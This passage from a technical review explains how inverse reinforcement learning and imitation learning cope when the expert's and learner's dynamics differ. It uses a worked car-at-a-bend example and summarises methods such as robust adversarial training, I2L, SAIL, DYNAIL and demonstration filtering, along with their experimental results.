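Suppose every exit leads back to the bend, one step later, and γ is 0.9. An optimal expert in the worn car drives slowly. A learner that matches this expert in the grippy car loses 1.65 per lap, or 7.8 in total after discounting. The bound is 324, but two drivers can differ by at most 33, which is the gap between one who spins on every lap and one who always makes a fast exit. The bound is more useful when the cars differ less. If they spin on 5 and 6 per cent of fast bends, it is 7.2. With γ at 0.99, however,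 the bound for these same cars rises to 792, which again exceeds the largest possible difference between two drivers.

Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, citing an example in which the loss is γd/(1 − γ). The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but at γ = 0.9 the loss is only a tenth of the bound.

### Small errors in the dynamics

Bounding the loss in one environment does little to establish whether the inferred reward is right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner must have exactly the right dynamics to guarantee that it infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The result holds for optimal and soft-optimal experts, and for almost any other natural model of how an expert's behaviour depends on a reward. They presumed that nearly correct dynamics would lead to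 similar policies, but left the question open.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee in general. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs of rewards. If the assumed dynamics are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward.

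In the bend example, suppose the driver of the grippy car, which spins on 5 per cent of fast bends, values a fast exit at 13, a slow exit at 1 and a spin at −194. Going fast then beats going slow by an average of 0.95 × 13 + 0.05 × (−194) − 1 = 1.65, so the laps look the same as before. A learner that assumes the car spins on 6 per cent of fast bends concludes that the driver would prefer to go fast in such a car. With these values, going fast in that car is actually worse than going slow by 0.42. A smaller error in the dynamics can have the same effect if the rewards are more extreme. For example, if the learner assumes 5.1 per cent, rewards of 103, 1 and −1,904 also lead it to the wrong conclusion.

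The theorem is about the worst case, so a single pair of rewards like these rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of candidate rewards may avoid the problem, provided the set includes the true reward. If the learner knows that the exits are worth 3 and 1, assuming 6 per cent instead of 5 changes the inferred value of a spin only from −4 to −2.8. In the worn car it then goes fast with probability 0.29 instead of 0.18, so the error does not reverse its preference.

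A wrong discount factor causes the same kind of failure as wrong dynamics, but a wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

### Training against an opponent

Viano and colleagues propose a remedy for learners that don't know the expert's dynamics. During training, the learner's action takes effect with probability α. Otherwise, an opponent takes the action that harms the learner most. This interference simulates a range of altered dynamics, so the learner can train entirely in its own environment.

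In each round, the algorithm computes how often the learner and opponent together visit each state. It then adjusts the rewards to bring those frequencies closer to the expert's, and solves the game between the two players with the new rewards. After training, the learner acts without the opponent.

A three-state example shows how adding an opponent can help. From the start state, the good action is meant to lead to a good state worth 1, and the bad action always leads to a bad state worth −1. In the expert's environment the good action leads to the bad state 10 per cent of the time, but in the learner's it never fails. The expert always chooses the good action. To match the expert's visits to the bad state, the standard learner chooses the bad action 10 per cent of the time, which reduces its value from 9 to 7.2 when γ = 0.9. If an opponent takes over 10 per cent of the time and produces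 those visits instead, the learner can match the expert while always choosing the good action, and it loses no value.

The general guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. The bound for the robust method adds a term proportional to 1 − α, so a stronger opponent weakens the theoretical guarantee. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

Viano and colleagues (2021) tested the robust method on four gridworlds with linear rewards and one with a non-linear reward that a neural network had to learn. The chance that a move sent the agent to a random cell ranged from 0 to 20 per cent for the expert and from 0 to 10 per cent for the learner. The standard method did worse as the expert's environment became noisier, while the robust method often stayed close to the optimal policy for the true reward. A variant of the robust method for continuous states and actions also beat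 its standard counterpart.

When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. Viano and colleagues attribute this to robust training being too cautious. The three-state example suggests another reason, which is that an opponent can account for an expert whose moves failed more often than the learner's, but not less often.

The main comparisons report the best of four opponent strengths, so they show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen strength. An opponent that is too weak leaves a loss that grows with the mismatch, and one that is too strong slightly reduces performance. Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about half the estimated distance d, which requires at least a rough idea of the expert's dynamics.

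### Training in an imperfect simulator

Robotics engineers often have recordings from the real world but can train only in a simulator. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of opponent for this problem. The expert acts in the real environment, while the learner trains in a simulator with the wrong dynamics and must then act in the real environment without further training. The recordings contain states but no actions, so a discriminator compares pairs of successive states.

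The "real" environment in these tests was a standard simulation of one of five robots. For training, the researchers changed either the robot's mass or its joint friction to between half and twice the original value. Each learner received ten demonstrations. Over three training runs per setting, learners trained against a suitable opponent transferred better than those trained by the same method without one. They also performed better when mass or friction changed again at test time.

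The suitable strength varied with the robot and the mismatch. Viano and colleagues found it by running the trained policies in the real environment and comparing their scores. This takes far less experience than training there, but it still requires access to the real robot.

Adding an opponent also doesn't help when the driver misjudges the tyres. If that driver and the learner both use the worn car, their dynamics are identical, so d is zero. Standard matching then copies the driver perfectly, including every unnecessary spin.

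### Estimating the dynamics and the reward together

Another approach is to infer what the driver believed. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, distinguish three unknowns: the expert's reward, the dynamics the expert believes in, and the real dynamics. Their method chooses all three to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations,

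Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s′|s,a)],

where the sum runs over all recorded steps. The policy π depends on the reward and on the expert's beliefs, while P describes the real dynamics.

Estimating the reward and dynamics together uses information that counting transitions would miss. Experts seldom take bad actions, so the recordings contain few examples of what those actions do. But when an expert avoids an action, that is evidence that the action leads to a bad outcome.

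Herman and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks based on satellite images. Moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground and 30 per cent in forest, so the expert had to weigh short cuts against reliability. With few demonstrations, joint estimation recovered more accurate dynamics and a more accurate policy than maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated from transition counts. It also predicted the expert's behaviour better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second image. All these tests assumed that the expert knew the real dynamics. The recorded transitions could therefore inform estimates of both the real dynamics and the expert's beliefs about them, but the researchers did not test the method on experts with mistaken beliefs.

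The two-car example becomes ambiguous if the driver's beliefs can differ from reality. The lap outcomes show that the worn car spins on half of its fast bends, but the choices show only that the driver values going fast 1.65 more than the alternative. If the exits are worth 3 and 1, every row of the table explains both facts equally well.

| Chance of a spin the driver believes in | Reward for a spin | Probability of going fast in the worn car if the driver knew the truth |
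|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −32 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 (true) | −4 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.84 |

More laps of the same kind can't determine which row is right. If we assume the driver is well informed, we would choose the last row. In general, a learner also can't recover both a reward and a model of the expert's behaviour from one dataset by looking for the simplest combination, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

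Avoiding an explicit model of the dynamics doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, estimate the expert's Q-function directly from the recorded transitions, as a linear function of unknown reward weights. They choose the weights that best explain the expert's actions. Their methods performed competitively with others that were given the dynamics. For the mistaken driver, though, the recorded transitions come from the worn car, so with the exits fixed at 3 and 1, this procedure also gives a spin a value of 2.3.

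Outside information about the reward or the beliefs does help. If the engineer knows that the driver values a spin at −4, they can infer from the choices that the driver believes the probability of a spin is 0.05, and so detect the mistake. Herman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a known reward improves estimates of the dynamics. Watching the driver for longer could also help if the driver learns from experience. After enough spins, a driver who had misjudged the tyres would go fast less often, with the probability falling from 0.84 towards 0.18, whereas a driver who valued a spin at 2.3 would have no reason to change.

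## Matching states and filtering demonstrations instead

A learner that has to drive only one car, and can practise in it, may not need the driver's reward. The driver's laps show where the car went and how the driver used the controls. Different tyres change the effect of the controls, but the same line through a bend may still be good. Some methods therefore imitate only the states in the demonstrations. Others correct for the difference in dynamics, or drop the laps that the learner's car can't reproduce.

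### Indirect imitation

The simplest state-only method is GAIL with a classifier whose input is states without actions. In a variant called GAIfO, the input is pairs of successive states. Pairs are harder to match because the learner may have no action that takes it from one demonstrated state to the next, as *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) points out.

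Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, replace the expert with the learner's own best attempts. Their method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), keeps a buffer of five runs that the learner produced in the target environment. A network called the critic, g, learns to give high values to the expert's states and low values to the states in the buffer. Its output may change only gradually between similar states. Under that limit, the largest gap it can achieve is the Wasserstein distance,

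W = max over g {E_expert[g(s)] − E_buffer[g(s)]},

which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of states into the other.

The learner then completes more runs, and the critic scores each one by averaging g over its states. If a new run scores higher than the lowest-scoring run in the buffer, it replaces that run. Meanwhile, AIRL trains the policy to imitate both the states and the actions in the buffer. These actions come from the learner's environment, so the method never needs the expert's actions.

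The justification is a lower bound on the objective AIRL would have with the expert's own data:

E_expert[f(s,a)] ≥ E_buffer[f(s,a)] − L W(expert, buffer).

Here f is the function inside AIRL's discriminator and L limits how quickly f can change. The distance in the bound covers states and actions, but the critic compares only states. Two cars can follow the same path with different steering, so a small distance between their states doesn't guarantee a small distance in the bound.

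Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on four simulated robots, using one expert run of 1,000 states and averaging over eight training runs. The table shows the results with gravity halved for the learner.

| Robot | GAIfO, same gravity | I2L, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
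| Hopper | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |

Other changes gave similar results. Doubling the density of HalfCheetah's body lowered state-only GAIL's score from 5,974 to 923 and I2L's from 5,240 to 3,975. Tripling the friction in the hopper's joints lowered state-only GAIL's score from 2,130 to 810 and I2L's from 2,751 to 2,084.

GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L, even when they also had the expert's actions. Gangwani and Peng explain that actions from the source environment are of little use once the dynamics change. This result is consistent with the argument against fitting a Q-function to those actions, though the tests included no Q-based learner. It is weaker evidence against transferring rewards, because AIRL had to imitate the source expert directly in the altered environment, rather than recovering a reward in the source environment and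 then retraining on it.

### Which states count as close

A worn car can't reproduce the grippy car's mix of outcomes, so a state-matching learner aims for the nearest mix it can reach. Which mix is nearest depends on how the learner measures distance between states.

Suppose the learner compares only how the laps end. If all three outcomes are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance is smallest when the learner goes fast with probability 0.84, as a copy of the driver would. If a spin is more than twice as far from a clean fast exit as a slow exit is, the probability that minimizes the distance drops to 0.08, and the learner averages 0.87 per lap instead of −0.26.

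The choice of distance therefore influences the learner's behaviour much as a reward would. The driver's reward for a clean fast exit is 2 higher than for a slow exit and 7 higher than for a spin, so distances from the clean fast exit in those proportions would lead to the safe behaviour. But to choose those distances, an engineer would already need to know roughly what the driver wants. Distances based on position and speed could easily be wrong, because a car sliding sideways at speed may be closer to a clean fast exit on those measures than a slow car is.

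Random outcomes also cause a problem for I2L. Half of the worn car's fast laps end cleanly. Those laps score well and stay in the buffer, so driving fast looks safer than it is. The discriminator can partly offset this, because spins are common in the learner's current laps and rare in the buffer. The problem is largely absent in the simulated robots because their physics is deterministic.

### Predicting the expert's next state

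State alignment adds step-by-step guidance to the overall comparison of states. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019) explain in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* that the comparison isn't enough by itself, because an expert that completes 100 cycles and a learner that completes only ten in the same time can visit the same states in roughly the same proportions.

In their method, SAIL, one network learns from the demonstrations to propose the next state. An inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to another, then supplies an action for reaching it. This model first trains on random moves in the learner's environment. The resulting action is a default, and the learner pays a penalty for departing from it. The learner also receives the reward

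r(s,s′) = (1/T) [φ(s′) − E_expert φ(s)],

where φ is a critic like the one in I2L and T is the length of the run. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to minus the Wasserstein distance. The default keeps the learner on the expert's path, and the reward helps it return from states where the default is unreliable.

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations from a standard ant and a standard swimmer to train learners with altered bodies. The table shows averages over 20 trials.

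| Learner's body | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, shorter front legs | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| Ant, twice the density | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| Ant, a tenth of the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| Swimmer, altered proportions | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |
| Swimmer, a twentieth of the density | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| Swimmer, 2.5 times the density | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |

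SAIL was the only method that did well with every body, although cloning beat it on the light ant and AIRL beat it on the heavy swimmer. AIRL's ant scores are little evidence of how it handles changed dynamics, because it had already failed on the unaltered ant, scoring −394 with 50 demonstrations against the expert's 6,191. AIRL matched the expert on the unaltered swimmer and scored close to SAIL on two of the three altered swimmers. On the third, the simulator produced numerical errors in several AIRL runs.

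The learner's body can be very different from the expert's, as long as the learner can follow the expert's route. In a maze, a four-legged ant that learned from a simple moving point reached the other side in 80 per cent of attempts.

When the proposed next state at the bend is a fast exit, SAIL's inverse dynamics model must output "fast", because going slow never leads there. It would do so even if going fast made the car spin 99 times in 100. Across all the driver's laps, SAIL's default action is therefore "fast" with probability 0.84, and only the critic's reward can make the learner more careful. That reward again depends on the distance between a spin and a clean exit.

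Among more recent methods, the state-matching SFM did well in Gui and colleagues' 2026 comparison, but only with some of a target expert's states.

### Penalising unfamiliar outcomes

A learner can also keep the expert's actions and correct for what has changed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, look for a policy whose runs in the target environment would be likely among the expert's runs in the source. Writing out that objective gives the usual adversarial imitation reward plus η times a correction:

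Φ(s,a,s′) = log P_source(s′|s,a) − log P_target(s′|s,a).

The correction is negative when an action leads to a state that is less likely in the expert's environment than in the learner's, and the weight η scales the correction.

The method, DYNAIL, estimates the correction without modelling either set of dynamics. One classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the source, given the state, action and next state. A second estimates the same probability from the state and action alone. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's removes the effect of the expert and learner choosing different actions, and leaves Φ. The method needs the expert's recorded transitions, including actions, and the learner's own transitions in the target, but it doesn't need a reward or access to the source environment.

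In the worn car, the correction is log(0.5/0.5 × 0.95/0.5) = 0.64 for a clean fast exit and log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30 for a spin. When η is 1, their average of −0.83 reduces the lead of fast over slow from 1.65 to 0.82. The learner then goes fast with probability 0.69 and averages −0.04 per lap, which is better than the copy's −0.26 but well below the 0.73 averaged by the worn car's own driver. If the learner's tyres were so bad that every fast lap ended in a spin, the probability of going fast would fall to 0.21.

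The same correction makes matters worse in the other direction. If the demonstrations come from the worn car and the learner has the grippy one, going fast has an average correction of −0.49, because it ends cleanly more often than it did for the expert. The learner goes fast with probability 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the worn car's driver and a correct value of 0.84. For any action, the average correction is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcome probabilities, so it can't be positive. DYNAIL therefore favours actions that work as they did for the expert, whether the others have become better or worse.

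Liu and colleagues assume that anything that can happen in the target can also happen in the source. If the grippy car never spun, a single spin in the worn car would carry an infinite penalty, and in practice they cap the correction. They also prove a bound on how far the learned policy departs from the expert's occupancy measure, but it applies to running the policy in the source environment, so it doesn't guarantee good driving in the target.

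DYNAIL had 40 expert runs for each task, and the results cover 20 trials. On an unaltered ant robot, it did about as well as cloning, AIRL and the other baselines. It beat them when the ant had one leg disabled, and by a wider margin when two were disabled. It also beat them on three other robots with broken joints. On a running robot with an obstacle behind it, DYNAIL even beat a policy trained on the true reward. That policy had learned to run backwards into the obstacle, because running backwards was easier and also earned reward, whereas the demonstrations showed the robot running forwards.

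### Discarding demonstrations the learner can't reproduce

When demonstrations come from many agents, a learner can try to use only the suitable demonstrations. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh give each demonstration two scores. For the feasibility score, the learner starts from the demonstration's first state in a simulator of the target. At each step, an inverse dynamics model outputs the action that should take the learner to the demonstrator's next state. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as the average distance between the learner's path and the demonstration grows.

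The optimality score compares the demonstration's total reward G with the best total G* among feasible demonstrations that started nearby:

w = exp(−(G − G*)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the score falls. Taking the starting position into account prevents the learner from discarding good drives merely because they began far from the goal. The product of the two scores determines how often GAIL samples from each demonstration.

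In the driving test with slow and fast cars, the learner controls only the steering and must get around an obstacle to reach a goal. The table gives final scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL on all demonstrations | −6,218 | −6,232 |
| SAIL | −5,743 | −8,976 |
| Feasibility score only | −7,364 | −7,188 |
| Raw total reward, ignoring the starting position | −4,812 | −5,913 |
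| Both scores | −654 | −1,429 |

Combining feasibility and optimality worked far better than anything else, but filtering by feasibility alone did worse than not filtering. Far more of the demonstrations showed poor driving than came from a car with the other speed, so the test mainly measures how well a method removes bad drivers. Cao and Sadigh's swimmer experiment gives clearer evidence that feasibility helps, because almost half of its demonstrations came from a different body. Filtering by optimality alone gave scores of 63 and 150 on the two bodies, and adding feasibility raised them to 122 and 167.

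A feasible lap can still be unwise to imitate. The worn car can reproduce a clean fast exit half the time, so these laps get an average feasibility of about 0.5. The optimality score favours them because they earned their driver a reward of 3, while the slow laps earned 1. With σ = 1, clean fast exits make up about 95 per cent of the weighted data, up from 80 per cent of the original laps. Training on the weighted data would therefore tend to make the worn car go fast even more often. This is less of a danger in Cao and Sadigh's tasks, because a path that the learner can reproduce earns it the same reward the demonstrator received.

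The filter also needs each demonstration's total reward, which most imitation learners don't have. At the bend, the lap totals directly give the values 3, 1 and −4, which were hard to infer from the driver's choices with inverse reinforcement learning. A learner with those totals could calculate the right behaviour from its own chance of a spin and would not need the filter.

### Sorting demonstrations into groups first

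A follow-up, *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021), learns feasibility by training a policy to follow the demonstrations as closely as it can. Qiu, Wu and colleagues object in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations* (2022) that a single policy can't follow demonstrators who behave in very different ways, so its failure to follow one of them doesn't prove that that demonstrator's path is infeasible.

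Their method first groups similar demonstrations. It trains a network to give similar representations to two excerpts from the same demonstration and different representations to excerpts from different ones, while a clustering step assigns the demonstrations to groups. Within each group, GAIL trains a policy in the learner's environment. GAIL's discriminator estimates how likely each demonstrated transition is to have come from that policy, and a final round of imitation weights the transition by that estimate. Unlike Cao and Sadigh's filter, this one doesn't require the reward for each demonstration.

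Filtering helps most when most of the data are unsuitable. Qiu and colleagues trained a hopper under a gravity of 12 with demonstrations from gravities of 15, 9.8, 2 and 1. As demonstrations from the two weakest gravities went from equalling the others in number to outnumbering them 50 to 1, plain GAIL's score fell from 2,926 to 739, while the filtered version's fell only from 3,259 to 2,890. Pooling was less harmful on HalfCheetah, where GAIL scored 2,389 with the smallest share of unsuitable demonstrations and 2,367 with the largest.

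Qiu and colleagues also built a driving task with two obstacles. The demonstrators' cars had speeds of 1, 1 and 5 and faced obstacles of different widths, while the learner's car had a speed of 1 and faced a new combination of widths. Their method performed best. An inverse-dynamics filter like Cao and Sadigh's improved quickly at first and then got worse. They attribute this to the filter identifying only some of the usable demonstrations.

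They assume the demonstrations are optimal for the learner and focus on nearly deterministic dynamics. The worn car violates both assumptions. If all the grippy driver's laps fall into one group, GAIL in the worn car settles on going fast with probability 0.80. The ideal discriminator then gives clean fast exits a weight of 0.33, slow exits 0.55 and spins 0.91. The driver's rare spins get the highest weight because the worn car reproduces them easily.

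### Slippery ground

None of these studies varies tyre friction, and neither driving experiment models tyre forces. Changing a car's speed or an obstacle's width affects which paths are possible, but it doesn't make the same manoeuvre riskier.

The closest tests involve robots whose feet slip. Qiu and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with a foot friction of 19.9 on demonstrations from walkers with frictions of 24.8, 9.9, 3.9 and 1.1. With the most balanced mixture, their method scored 2,077 and plain GAIL scored 318. With ten times as many demonstrations from the two most slippery settings, the scores were 1,629 and 287. Liu and colleagues used DYNAIL to train a four-legged robot to walk on ground with a friction of 0.1, using demonstrations from ground where friction varied between 0.1 and 4.5. The robot practised on the slippery ground while it learned, and they report that DYNAIL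 again beat the other methods.
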